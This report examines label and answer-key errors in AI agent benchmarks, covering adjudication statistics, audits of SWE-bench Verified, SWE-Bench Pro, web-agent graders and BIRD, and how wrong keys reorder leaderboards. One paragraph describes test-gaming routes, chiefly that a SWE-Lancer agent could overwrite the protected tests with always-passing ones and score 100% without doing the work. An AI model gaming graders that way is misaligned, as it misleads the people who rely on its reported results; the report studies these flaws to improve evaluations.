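Passonneau and Carpenter applied the model to the meanings of 45 English words, with around 1,000 sentences for most words. A pool of 228 online workers gave each sentence up to 25 labels. Each final label cost $0.33, compared with $0.70 for a single label from a trained student, and most of the sentences the students labelled had only one label. Agreement among the students was low, with an alpha below 0.50 for 20 of the words. Yet for 42 of the 45 words, the model gave at least 80% of its labels a probability above 0.99.

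That confidence depends on an assumption stated in *Crowdsourcing via Annotator Co-occurrence Imputation and Provable Symmetric Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2021), that the labellers' answers are independent given the true label. When 25 people share a misunderstanding, the model treats their answers as 25 separate pieces of evidence. In 19% of the sentences with the verb "meet", the students chose the sense "meet a need", while most of the online workers chose "satisfy a condition". The dictionary's editors removed the second of these senses from their next version. For sentences like these, a high probability may only mean that many people preferred one of two nearly identical definitions.

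An extension called GLAD also estimates how easy each item is. It sets the probability of a correct label at 1 / (1 + exp(−αβ)), where α is the labeller's ability and β is the item's easiness. Even an expert is guessing when β is near zero. This helps with hard items but not with misleading ones, because if every labeller is wrong about an item, the labels look the same as they would for an easy item with the opposite answer.

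The usual design for agent benchmarks also produces too few labels. When two people answer yes-or-no questions about the same items, their answers form a table with three independent proportions, but Dawid and Skene's model has five unknowns: how common "yes" is, and two error rates for each person. Many different sets of error rates fit the same table equally well. If three people label every item, there are seven proportions and seven unknowns, which is just enough. The FDA warns more generally that models of this kind can fit the same data equally well yet give very different estimates of accuracy, and recommends reporting results under different assumptions.

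For a benchmark with a few hundred tasks, a careful third review of the disputed items is usually more useful than a better statistical model for combining labels, because only an adjudicator can find evidence that both labellers overlooked. The model is more useful when a team has many cheap labels per item or wants to find out which labellers are too strict.

### Deference and forced answers

An adjudicator who sees both labels may defer to the more senior or more confident labeller, which raises the error rate. When two equally accurate people disagree, each is wrong half the time. If the adjudicator defers to the senior one in 40% of disputes and judges the rest with a 10% error rate, the error rate on disputed items is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 26%. The formula then gives a final error rate of 5.7% instead of 2.8%. If the adjudicator always defers, the final error rate is 10%, the same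 as for one labeller working alone.

Deferring to one labeller does less harm if that labeller is better. In the disputes that Lin and colleagues report, always siding with GPT-5.5 would have matched the human ruling in 69 of 105 cases. This is better than a coin flip, but GPT-5.5's label was still wrong or unsupported in about a third of them.

Duggan and colleagues worried that vocal leaders would sway the panel, so they hid the radiologists' names from one another and had them comment in a random order. They didn't compare this with a discussion under real names, so their study doesn't show how much anonymity helps. But anonymity takes almost no effort to add, and anonymous reviewers can still persuade each other with evidence. In one case, a radiologist who was outvoted on an enlarged heart persuaded the others by measuring it against the width of the chest.

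An adjudicator may also impose one answer on an ambiguous item. The formula doesn't cover such items, because it applies only when each item has one right answer. Duggan and colleagues publish an X-ray on which some readers saw air around the lung and others did not. After discussion, one of two panels labelled it "present" and the other "absent". Someone who had only one panel's final label would not know about the disagreement.

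Having a second adjudicator independently review a sample of the disputed items would show how often this happens. If the two adjudicators often disagree, the tasks or the guidelines are probably at fault. Adjudicators also need permission to leave an item unresolved, which Lin and colleagues allowed for four judgements.

Deleting the open items would make a benchmark look cleaner than it is. The FDA faces the same problem with diagnostic tests that return unclear results, and one option it suggests is to report accuracy twice, counting those results first as positive and then as negative. Benchmark developers can likewise score every model under both readings of a disputed key. The ranking depends on the adjudicator's choice only if the models' order changes between the two.

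## How many errors survive labelling by several people?

At least 82 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified (16%) had serious faults, although three developers had labelled and accepted each task. Audits of other agent benchmarks have found errors on a similar scale, some in tasks that people had already reviewed for those same errors.

### Screening SWE-bench in 2024

Each task in the original SWE-bench comes from a problem reported in one of 12 open-source Python projects. An agent receives the report and the code as it stood before the fix, and has to change the code so that hidden tests pass. Some of these tests fail on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed. Others check that the change hasn't broken anything else. The projects' developers wrote the tests to check their own fix, which serves as the reference solution, and not to grade other people's solutions.

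In one task, a user of the machine-learning library scikit-learn reported that a function ignored its "copy" setting. The library's developers decided to retire the setting, so their test requires a warning with particular wording. The agent never sees the discussion in which they chose that wording, so the task is almost impossible.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes an attempt to remove such tasks. Ninety-three developers with Python experience screened 1,699 randomly chosen tasks. They first had to pass a test based on 50 tasks that OpenAI's engineers had labelled with particular care. Three developers then labelled each task separately, scoring two faults from 0 to 3: a report that was too vague, and tests that would reject valid solutions. A score of 2 or 3 meant the task was unfit for use. The developers could also flag any other major problem.

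The procedure had no adjudicator because it used the most severe of the three labels. At least one developer objected to the report in 38.3% of tasks and to the tests in 61.1%. Counting other problems as well, the screening removed 68.3% of tasks. OpenAI acknowledged that the screening was probably overzealous but wanted high confidence in the tasks that remained. The team then reduced the roughly 540 remaining tasks to 500 by keeping as many of the longer ones as possible and drawing the rest at random.

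The screening helped. GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the new one. The new set's larger share of quick tasks explains some of the rise, but scores also rose among tasks of similar estimated difficulty, which suggests that the developers removed impossible tasks and not just hard ones.

### The second audit

By early 2026 the best models solved about 80% of SWE-bench Verified, and progress had slowed. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines whether the models or the tasks were responsible for the remaining failures. The team selected 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task independently, and a further team checked every problem they reported. The percentages in the audit correspond to these counts:

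| Fault | Tasks | Share of the 138 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests demand a particular implementation | 49 | 35.5% |
| Tests check functions that the report doesn't mention | 26 | 18.8% |
| Other | 7 | 5.1% |
| Total | 82 | 59.4% |

Those 82 tasks are 16.4% of the benchmark, which is a minimum error rate because the engineers didn't review the other 362 tasks. o3 usually solved those, so their tests accept at least some solutions, but they could still reject valid solutions that differ from o3's or accept wrong ones. The company's other reason for abandoning the benchmark was contamination. Models had seen some tasks and fixes during training, so they could pass an unfair test by remembering what it required.

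One of the 49 tasks with overly narrow tests concerns pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of Python code. A user complained that it ignored type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. The developers' fix added a helper function, `get_annotation`. That name doesn't appear in the user's report, but the test file imports the function before it runs any test. If an agent solves the problem with a function of a different name, the import fails and the agent fails the task.

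OpenAI's *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions* had warned the 2024 developers about tests that, like this one, rely on a new function name, variable name or error message found only in the reference solution. All three developers accepted the task anyway. The defect is a single name in an import line, well away from the checks a reviewer would study. Someone who has just read the fix also knows what `get_annotation` is and can easily forget that an agent wouldn't.

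In another example, from the mathematics library SymPy, the task describes one bug in a root-finding function, but the original fix dealt with three bugs and the tests cover them all. Models often fix the described bug and then fail the tests for the other two. The 2024 developers could have noticed this too, because the instructions told them to open the original fix first, and its summary lists all three bug numbers.

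Unrelated oversights can't easily explain so many surviving faults. Suppose each developer independently missed one faulty task in five. All three would then miss a given faulty task only 0.8% of the time (0.2³), and about nine faulty tasks would have remained among the 540 survivors. To leave 82 in a set of 500, each developer would have had to miss about 40% of them. This calculation treats every removed task as truly faulty, and if some were sound, the miss rate would have to be even higher. More plausibly, some faults were hard for everyone to see, like the misleading items in the earlier model of adjudication.

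An outside estimate had been much lower, with Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, putting the share of flawed tasks at 5% to 10%. They identified 85 tasks that none of five leading systems had solved, examined 40 of them and judged 14 invalid. Applied to all 85, that rate gives about 30 invalid tasks, or 6% of the benchmark. Including tasks that only one or two systems had solved raised the estimate to 10%. They expected few flaws among the other tasks, mainly because three people had already screened every task.

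Brand and Denain counted doubtful cases as invalid to get an upper bound, yet the later audit's lower bound of 16.4% is well above it. The two audits examined different selections of tasks, and the later one had more reviewers for each task. But Brand and Denain also relied on the reputation of the 2024 screening for the tasks they didn't examine.

### Audits of SWE-Bench Pro

When OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) describes safeguards against the defect in the pyreverse task. People rewrote each task description, added a list of requirements based on the tests and, where necessary, stated the class and function names that the tests expected. Reviewers dropped tests that were irrelevant or too broad. The team's conference summary of the paper adds that a professional engineer reviewed every problem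 and confirmed that it was solvable.

The recommendation lasted less than five months. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates its withdrawal to 8 July 2026. The audit behind the withdrawal, described in OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, covered the 731 public tasks. An automatic filter examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as potentially broken. Those 286 then went through two parallel reviews.

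In one review, AI agents investigated each task in its own software environment, where they could run the tests and inspect the surrounding code. After the agents had repeated this several times, a researcher read their summaries and made the final decision. The review found that 200 of the 731 tasks (27.4%) were broken.

In the other, five experienced engineers reviewed each flagged task. They judged it from the description, the tests and the reference solution before looking at the filter's analysis, and referred disagreements for further review. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%. OpenAI's overall estimate was about 30%.

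The engineers' fault categories overlapped with the agents' in 74% of cases. In the other 26%, the two reviews may still have agreed that a task was broken, because a task can have both a vague description and unfair tests. The engineers also chose several categories more often than the agents did. The largest difference was in tests that miss part of the work, which the engineers considered the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark (about 69 tasks) and the agents in 4.1% (30 tasks).

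Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed. If 5% of those were broken, the total would rise by about 22.

Other audits of the same benchmark reached different figures. An independent developer who examined the whole public set judged 15% to 24% of tasks unsolvable because the description was ambiguous or the tests were too narrow. Another read 100 random tasks and most often found tests that were too lenient. In a third audit, which VentureBeat described in May 2026, the company Datacurve ran ten model configurations three times on each of 30 random tasks and had a language model judge the results. It reported that the tests rejected correct work 24% of the time and accepted wrong work 8.5% of the time. For its own rival benchmark, DeepSWE, it reported rates of 1.1% and 0.3%.

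*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a revised version of the benchmark, has the highest figure. It changes 480 of the original 731 tasks, repairing 391 and removing 89, which leaves 642.

| Audit | What it covered | What counted as an error | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five engineers per task | 286 flagged tasks | Any serious fault, including lenient tests | 34.1% of all tasks |
| Agents, then a researcher | The same 286 tasks | The same | 27.4% of all tasks |
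| Independent developer | All public tasks | The task is unsolvable | 15% to 24% of tasks |
| Datacurve | 900 runs on 30 random tasks | The tests misjudge a run | 24% for correct work, 8.5% for wrong work |
| Revision for version 2 | All public tasks | The task needs repair or removal | 66% of tasks |

Different definitions explain much of the spread. The independent developer's range leaves out lenient tests, which the engineers counted as a fault, because they don't make a task unsolvable. Without the tasks whose main fault was lenient tests, the engineers' figure falls from 34.1% to 24.7% and the agents' from 27.4% to 23.3%, both close to the top of the developer's range. The 66% figure is higher partly because it includes fixable tasks, such as those with a requirement missing from the description.

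Datacurve counted runs rather than tasks, so the 24% rejection rate could come from a few tasks whose tests reject nearly every valid solution or from many tasks with slightly narrow tests. With only 30 tasks, a handful of bad ones would also change the rate a lot.

The way an audit searches also affects which faults it finds. Before the revision, one audit compared each task's description with its tests and reference solution, without running anything, and flagged 161 tasks. Another examined failed runs by four agent configurations and flagged 54. Only 15 tasks appeared on both lists. If the two audits had flagged tasks at random, they would have shared about 12. An audit that uses only one of these methods will probably miss many of the faults that the other finds.

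Sometimes a test requires the wrong answer. In a task from the software project Flipt, an operator meaning "is not one of" should return true when a value is not in a list. The test requires false, because the original code had a bug and the benchmark copied the test that came with it. An agent that implements the description correctly will therefore fail. The project's developers had reviewed and accepted that code, so a benchmark can contain wrong tests even if it uses only fixes that a real project adopted.

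### Web and desktop benchmarks

Answer keys other than software tests also reject correct work. Dong and colleagues reviewed 150 recorded failures and found that the grader or the task was at fault in 15.3%. For another 3.3%, the recording didn't contain enough evidence to decide.

Two language models labelled all 150 runs. Two groups of people, who could not see the models' labels or each other's, then labelled all 74 runs on which the models had differed in any way and 30 on which they had agreed. The human groups gave the same verdict on 85.6% of these 104 runs (kappa 0.59). Agreement would probably have been higher on an ordinary sample, because this one included every run on which the models had differed.

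The estimated error rate depends heavily on who does the labelling. On the same 104 runs, one human group found 21 wrong verdicts, the other human group and GPT-5.5 each found 14, and Claude found 8. Dong and colleagues estimate an overall error rate of 15.3%, with a 95% interval of 10.4% to 22.0%, but that interval accounts only for which runs they sampled, not for uncertainty about the labels.

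Errors also took different forms in different benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Failed runs reviewed | Correct work rejected | Broken task |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld (desktop software) | 57 | 8 | 2 |
| WebArena (copies of websites) | 23 | 5 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena (sites with images) | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| AssistantBench (the open web) | 23 | 0 | 5 |
| WorkArena (office software) | 24 | 0 | 0 |

AssistantBench tasks broke when a search engine stopped responding or a site required the agent to prove it was human. WorkArena checks specific fields in database records, so a correct answer is less likely to take an unexpected form. But finding no errors in only 24 runs is still compatible with a true error rate of about 12%.

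Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025), in *AgentRewardBench*, had six experts label 1,302 web-agent runs, successes as well as failures, from four models on five benchmarks. The experts accepted 83.8% of the runs that the benchmarks' own rules had passed, but the rules had passed only 55.9% of the runs that the experts accepted. The success rate under the rules was therefore about two-thirds (55.9 / 83.8) of the rate that the experts found.

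The rules rejected many answers for trivial reasons. One WebArena task asks for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. The key is "Acadia National Park", and the rule rejected an agent's answer because it named the park in a full sentence. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's success rate across WebArena was 30.8% under the rules and 55.1% under the experts' judgments. For Qwen2.5-VL, the rates were 29.5% and 33.3%, so the errors affected some agents far more than others.

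The experts' labels are also limited, because most runs had only one labeller. A second person labelled GPT-4o's WebArena runs and agreed on success in 89.3% of them, which corresponds to a kappa of about 0.78 if both labellers accepted the same share of runs. That much disagreement could shift a success rate by a few points, but it can't explain a 24-point gap.

Dong and colleagues took 93 of their 150 runs from this same collection, which provides an independent check. Lù and colleagues' published results imply that about 24% of recorded failures on WebArena, and about 15% on VisualWebArena, were actually successes. Dong and colleagues found 5 of 23 (22%) and 3 of 23 (13%), respectively. The samples are small, but the two teams used different labellers and arrived at similar rates.

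Zhu and colleagues looked for errors in the benchmarks' design instead of in recorded runs. Their Agentic Benchmark Checklist covers task validity, which means that an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the ability being tested, and outcome validity, which means that the grader passes a run if and only if the agent completed the task. Of the ten popular benchmarks they assessed, seven had problems with task validity, seven had problems with outcome validity, and all ten had shortcomings in how they reported results.

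Many of the errors made agents look better than they were. SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, stored its tests in a password-protected archive, but an agent could overwrite the files without the password, replace every test with one that always passes, and score 100% without doing any work. KernelBench, a benchmark for writing fast programs for graphics processors, checked each program on random numbers but never varied the shape of the data or its arrangement in memory, so it overstated the share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points.

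Zhu and colleagues also used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, in which agents attack web applications. One of its graders treated a "sleep" command in the database log as proof that an attack had worked, but a command can appear in the log without running. This flaw raised measured performance by 32.5%. A labeller who read only the task description would have had no reason to suspect it.

### Why several labellers missed the same faults

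The 2024 developers judged the SWE-bench tasks without solving them. They read the issue report, the reference solution and the tests, and had to imagine which other solutions a competent engineer might write. Writing one and running the tests on it is a more direct check. If a test rejects half of all valid solutions, and two people independently write valid solutions, there is a 75% chance that the test will reject at least one of them and expose the fault.

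Solving the tasks for every label, though, would have taken one person more than two years of full-time work, assuming an hour for each of the 5,097 solutions (three for each of 1,699 tasks). Having one person solve each task that passes the first screening would reduce the number of solutions to about 540.

The developers also saw the reference solution before they judged the tests. A solution and the names its author chose tend to look obvious once someone has read them. People who have read the answer are therefore likely to underestimate how long a fix takes, and the developers' time estimates may reflect this. Brand and Denain report that METR had engineers fix four of the issues that the developers had expected to take under 15 minutes, and the engineers needed 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. However, four tasks are few, and the engineers may not have known the code well, whereas the estimates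 assumed a few hours of familiarisation.

The five engineers in the SWE-Bench Pro audit also saw the reference solution, yet they found many faults. They had some advantages over the 2024 developers. They reviewed only tasks that a filter had marked as suspicious, they were trained in the known types of fault, and they could look at models' attempts after forming a first judgment. When a model's working solution fails because of a function name, the reviewer can see an alternative to the reference solution instead of having to imagine one.

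In 2024 there were few such solutions to look at. A model that scores 33.2% fails 334 of the 500 tasks. Even if the 82 faulty tasks rejected every solution, they would account for at most a quarter of those failures, and most of the rest are real mistakes. A model that scores 80.9% fails only about 95 tasks, and the faulty ones could account for up to 86% of those failures. The true share is lower because models did pass some of the faulty tasks. Still, a reviewer will find faults far more quickly by reading a strong model's failures than a weak model's.

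This also means that a benchmark can seem fine for years and then appear to deteriorate as models improve, even though its tests haven't changed. Labelling before release can't fully replace another review after strong models have tried the tasks.

Finally, under the 2024 instructions, the developers had to score whether the tests would reject good solutions, but not whether they would accept bad ones. They could report the second problem only under "other issues". Adding more labellers with the same instructions would therefore have done little to find lenient tests.

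A stricter standard of evidence can help with both kinds of error. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026), an audit of the training collection SWE-Gym, counts a test as too strict only if the test rejects a concrete alternative fix. By that standard, 1,091 of 2,265 tasks had tests that rejected correct work. Models from two families carried out the audit, and both families confirmed the fault in 963 of those tasks. The models could still misjudge whether an alternative fix is correct, but someone who doubts the verdict can run the code and see what the test rejected.

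### Errors among recorded successes

Audits that review only failures can't show how often a benchmark passes wrong work. Suppose an agent passes 40 of 100 tasks, and a review of the 60 failures finds that six were correct. The agent's real score is 46% if all 40 passes were correct, but it is still 40% if six of them were wrong.

Evidence on incorrect solutions that pass SWE-bench Verified's tests comes from other research. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a study of three systems in which, on average, 7.8% of the solutions that passed were incorrect. A later project, SWE-ABS, added tests for cases that the original tests missed. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), the stronger tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 solutions that had previously passed, or about 20%.

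Lenient keys are also common outside software repair. *Veritas* (2026) tested the official graders of six agent benchmarks by giving them deliberately wrong or altered results. It found some grading that was too strict, but leniency was more common. In τ²-bench, 57 of the 146 tasks examined had a weak check. For 24 of them, the database comparison passed an agent that did nothing. The checks for the other 33 rejected an agent that did nothing but accepted one that got the task slightly wrong.

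The 20% figure from SWE-ABS calls for some caution because new tests can be wrong too. SWE-ABS inspected its added tests for all 500 tasks and found that in 53 tasks they required details of the reference solution, the same fault that the 2024 screening was meant to remove. It revised or removed those tests before counting the 2,184 rejections.

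## Are the labels reliable enough to rank models?

Wrong answer keys reorder two models only if they favour one over the other. Most labelling errors affect every model in much the same way, so even a benchmark with poor labels will usually rank a strong model above a weak one. Errors are more likely to change the order at the top of a leaderboard, where systems often differ by a point or two.

### How wrong keys change a gap

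Let k be the share of tasks with a wrong key, p the share of tasks that a model really gets right, and c its chance of passing a task whose key is wrong. If wrong keys are equally common on easy and hard tasks, then

score = p(1 − k) + ck

and the gap between models A and B is

(pA − pB)(1 − k) + k(cA − cB)

The first term is the true gap, slightly shrunk. The second is a bonus for whichever model passes more of the wrong-key tasks.

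Suppose 10% of answer keys are wrong, and model A answers 90% of tasks correctly while model B answers 88% correctly. If both models pass the wrongly keyed tasks equally often, A's measured lead shrinks from 2 points to 1.8. B overtakes A only if it passes those tasks over 18 points more often than A does (0.02 × 0.9 / 0.1). This threshold falls quickly as wrong keys become more common.

| Share of wrong keys | Advantage B needs on those tasks to erase a true gap of 2 points |
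|---|---|
| 3% (about the rate in SimpleQA) | 65 points |
| 10% | 18 points |
| 16% (the minimum for SWE-bench Verified) | 10.5 points |
| 30% (about the rate in SWE-Bench Pro) | 4.7 points |
| 50% | 2 points |

Two models of similar quality can differ by 18 points on such tasks for reasons that aren't obvious. B may have seen the benchmark during training and remember the function name that an unfair test requires. B may be more passive, which helps wherever a key accepts an unchanged database. Or B may share a habit with whoever wrote the keys, such as always reporting percentages as fractions.

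The shrinkage matters much less than chance in which tasks were chosen. If the two models get different results on 10% of tasks, the standard error of the gap is about √(0.1/n). That gives a 95% margin of 5.1 points either way on 150 tasks and 2.8 points on 500, so neither benchmark could reliably separate A from B even with perfect keys. A wrong key that fails every model has the same effect on a comparison as removing the task, so a benchmark of 500 tasks with 50 such keys ranks models about as precisely as one with 450 tasks and no wrong keys.

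The second term is more dangerous because adding tasks doesn't reduce it. If B passes wrong-key tasks 30 points more often than A, B gains 3 points and leads by 1.2. With 5,000 tasks, the margin of error would be under a point, so the models would be ranked in the wrong order by a gap larger than the margin of error.

The share of recorded failures due to wrong keys, which grows as models improve, is k(1 − c) / [k(1 − c) + (1 − k)(1 − p)]. With 10% wrong keys that no model passes, it rises like this:

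| True accuracy | Recorded score | Share of recorded failures due to wrong keys |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45% | 18% |
| 80% | 72% | 36% |
| 90% | 81% | 53% |
| 98% | 88% | 85% |

When models get nearly every task right, wrong answer keys can start to decide their ranking. If one model is right on 99% of tasks and another on 98.5%, the second can draw level by scoring 4.5 percentage points higher on the tasks with wrong keys.

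### Search engines under different assessors

The best evidence that rankings stay stable when annotators disagree comes from research on search engines. One assessor usually draws up the answer key for each query, which is a list of the relevant documents, but people disagree a great deal about relevance. Voorhees (2000), in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness*, tested whether this disagreement matters for TREC, a series of evaluations run by the US standards agency NIST. Two more assessors judged a sample of the documents for each query, and Voorhees ranked the same search systems using different combinations of the three assessors' labels.

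The assessors' judgements overlapped by only around 40%, yet the resulting rankings of systems were nearly the same. NIST's summary slide *Consistency* gives an average Kendall's tau of 0.938 between rankings. Kendall's tau is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so about 3% of the pairs of systems swapped places. The result was similar for other sets of queries, other measures of quality, and labels from groups instead of individuals. The scores did change, and in another set of slides NIST warns that a system's absolute score varies with the assessor and means little by itself.

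This is what the formula predicts when cA and cB are close. An assessor who is strict about one query marks down every system that returned the doubtful documents. The remaining differences mostly cancel out over many queries.

*Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections* (Parry, Fröbe and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment on a newer and harder case, the 43 queries of a 2019 TREC test. The queries come with no description of what the searcher wanted, so someone who typed "dog day afternoon meaning" could have meant the phrase or the film. Assessors also had to choose among four grades of relevance instead of two. Two researchers from a pool of eight relabelled each query's documents, and their kappa with the original labels was between 0.11 and 0.19. Even so, Kendall's tau between the old and new rankings averaged 0.88 to 0.90, so only 5% or 6% of pairs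 changed order.

That average covers everything from old keyword search to the latest language models, which are easy to tell apart even without a careful benchmark. Systems built on large language models, or trained to imitate them, moved the most under the new labels, and some versions that used GPT-4o fell significantly. Parry and colleagues also scored the new assessors' own labels as if a search engine had produced them. The labels scored 0.81, where 1 is a perfect ranking, and the leading systems already score between 0.78 and 0.80. Above the human score, a higher score may only reflect closer agreement with one assessor's opinions.

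Label errors are less likely to cancel out in agent benchmarks than in search tests. A search system's score on one query averages over several documents, each with its own label, whereas an agent usually gets a single verdict per task. A benchmark with 50 tasks therefore has only 50 verdicts over which errors can cancel.

### Is a second label worth the money?

If label noise rarely changes a ranking, paying two people to label the same item may be wasteful. *Don't Label Twice* (Dorner and Hardt, 2024) proves a version of this for classifiers that answer yes or no. With a fixed and large enough budget of labels, the best way to find the better of two classifiers is to label as many items as possible once each, which works better than taking a majority vote of three labels on a third as many items.

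Suppose labellers err on 10% of items and the budget is 1,500 labels. When two classifiers disagree on a yes-or-no item, a wrong label marks the wrong classifier as correct, so a label error rate of k multiplies the expected gap between their scores by 1 − 2k. A true gap of 2 points becomes 1.6 points with single labels and 1.9 points with majority votes of three, which have an error rate of 2.8%. But single labels cover 1,500 items and majority votes cover only 500. If the classifiers differ on 10% of items, the standard error is 0.8 points with single labels and 1.4 with majority votes. The better classifier therefore scores higher about 97.5% of the time with single labels and 91% with majority votes.

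Dorner and Hardt note that their result may not hold if label errors favour the worse classifier, if unlabelled items are expensive, or if people want to know a classifier's exact accuracy and not just its rank. They also mention that collecting two labels, and a third only to break a tie, might compete better with single labels, though it is harder to analyse. Many agent benchmarks use essentially this procedure.

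The cost exception is easy to work out. Suppose building and running an item costs as much as t labels. With independent errors of 10%, two labels plus a tie-breaker average 2.18 labels per item and leave an error rate of 2.8%. The information that a comparison gets for its money is proportional to (1 − 2k)² divided by the cost per item, so

- single labels give 0.80² / (t + 1)
- two labels and a tie-breaker give 0.944² / (t + 2.18)

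If items cost nothing, single labelling scores higher than double labelling, at 0.64 to 0.41. The two methods are equal when an item costs about as much as two labels (t ≈ 2), and double labelling is better value when items cost more than that. With more careful labellers, who err on 5% of items, the break-even cost rises to 4.5 labels.

Agent tasks also differ from yes-or-no questions because two agents can fail in different ways, and a wrong key often fails both. The task then doesn't help compare them, but it doesn't reward the worse agent either. Under that assumption, and again with 10% labeller errors, a second label is worthwhile only if creating and running a task costs more than about 14 labels. Many agent tasks cost that much. A label may take minutes, while writing the instructions, building the environment and checking the grader can take hours, and every model then has to run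 the task, often several times.

The argument for single labels holds for a cheap check on thousands of recorded runs, but not for the keys of a few hundred expensive tasks. Even for those keys, the calculation overstates the value of a second label, because it ignores errors that all annotators make. Dorner and Hardt themselves recommend collecting several labels per item on a small first sample, to test the instructions before labelling the rest.

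### Ten models under three labellers

*DelegationBench* is a good test of this for agent behaviour because its labellers disagreed a lot and nobody adjudicated. It has 156 short scenarios in which an agent is about to do something on a user's behalf, such as deleting a file or changing a meeting. The right response may be to act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact, or refuse. Three computer science students independently labelled every scenario, each in a different random order and without seeing any model's answers.

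All three students chose the same response in 79 scenarios, two agreed in 70, and all three differed in the other seven. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.437 for the four responses and 0.543 for the choice between acting and not acting. Ten models then answered each scenario five times. The table gives the percentage of answers that match each student's labels, and the percentage that match the majority label in the scenarios where all three students agreed and those where only two did.

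| Model | Student A | Student B | Student C | Unanimous scenarios | Two-to-one scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 65.4 | 57.3 | 78.8 | 83.5 | 62.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 64.4 | 55.6 | 77.9 | 82.3 | 60.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 60.4 | 52.7 | 77.9 | 79.0 | 57.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 56.2 | 51.2 | 72.8 | 74.2 | 55.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 56.8 | 49.1 | 68.6 | 74.2 | 44.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 56.4 | 47.8 | 67.4 | 71.4 | 47.1 |
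| Qwen 3.6 27B | 55.0 | 44.2 | 66.5 | 68.6 | 47.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.3 | 45.8 | 64.9 | 72.7 | 41.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 51.7 | 41.8 | 63.2 | 63.3 | 44.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 48.5 | 39.2 | 59.2 | 60.8 | 39.1 |

The scores depend heavily on which student's version is used. Claude Sonnet 5 scores 25.3 points higher under C than under B, which is more than the gap between the best and worst models under any single student. The models' ranking changes much less. Spearman rank correlations, where 1 means the same order, are 0.891 between A and B, 0.830 between A and C, and 0.976 between B and C. The same three models are at the top and the same two at the bottom under every student.

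The middle of the table is less stable. GPT-5.6 Sol is fourth under A, seventh under B and eighth under C. Claude Opus 4.8 is seventh under A and fourth under B and C. Seven of the 45 pairs of models change order between A and C. Some of these changes mean very little, because the models in fifth, sixth and seventh place under A are within 0.6 points of one another, which is less than the value of a single scenario.

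The 70 disputed scenarios rank the models in nearly the same order as the full set, with a correlation of 0.939, compared with 0.960 for the unanimous scenarios. Both correlations are slightly inflated because each subset makes up about half of the full set. The two subsets share no scenarios, and the correlation between their rankings is about 0.84. Sol drops from sixth on the unanimous scenarios to ninth on the disputed ones, and Qwen rises from eighth to fifth.

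When two of the students agree on a label, the third gives the same label in 74% to 80% of scenarios. The best model matches the majority label in 73.4%. As with the search systems, the leading models match the labels almost as often as people agree with one another, so further gains against these labels would be hard to interpret.

A ranking can also be stable but measure the wrong thing. The benchmark's author, Shiva Pochampally, wrote a keyword rule after seeing the scenarios. It asks for permission whenever the text around the instruction contains one of 14 risky words, and asks for information whenever one of 15 phrases suggests that a fact is missing. The rule matches the majority label in 69.1% of scenarios, more often than eight of the ten models do. But the benchmark also has 48 pairs of scenarios that differ in one important respect, such as whether the agent moves a file to the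 trash or deletes it for good. The rule changes its response in only 9 of these pairs (19%), while the models respond in the intended direction in 46% to 71% of them. Even if all three labellers agreed perfectly, the rule's match with their labels would still make it look better than it is.

### Rankings that changed after corrections

Doubts about rankings based on faulty answer keys are older than agent benchmarks. In 2021, Curtis Northcutt and colleagues found label errors in ten widely used test sets for images, text and sound, with an estimated average of at least 3.3%. When the mislabelled images were scored against corrected labels, smaller classifiers often did better on them than larger ones that had scored higher on the original labels. The larger models had apparently learned to reproduce some of the labellers' mistakes, an effect represented by the second term of the formula.

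The largest reordering so far is in BIRD, a benchmark whose builders used double-blind annotation followed by expert review. It tests whether an agent can turn an ordinary question into a correct query in SQL, the standard language for databases. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) reports an audit of 498 BIRD examples by Jin, Zhu and two colleagues. An agent they designed flagged suspicious examples, two of the researchers checked each flag independently, and all four discussed any disagreement. They found errors in 52.8% of the examples. One question is about pupils in "grades 1 through 12", but its answer key also counts kindergarten pupils, because the annotator thought that "K-12" meant the same thing.

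To see how errors in the examples affected the leaderboard, researchers corrected a random sample of 100 of the 1,534 examples in BIRD's development set and ran all 16 open-source agents from the leaderboard on the original and corrected versions. Scores changed by between −7% and +31% of their original value, and agents moved by up to nine places in each direction. The agent CHESS rose from 62% to 81%, and from seventh place to first.

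The small sample of 100 questions can't alone explain the change in ranking. Before any corrections, the ranking on those questions had a correlation of 0.85 with the ranking on the full set. After correction, the ranking on the same 100 questions had a correlation of only 0.32 with the uncorrected one. With 16 agents, that second figure is imprecise (a rough 95% interval runs from −0.2 to 0.7), so it doesn't show that the original order was worthless.

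Part of the change may come from clearer tasks, because Jin and Zhu corrected ambiguous questions and misleading background notes as well as the answer keys. The old ranking was a poor guide for a developer choosing an agent either way. But the study measures the combined effect of these corrections, and correcting the keys alone might have changed the ranking less.

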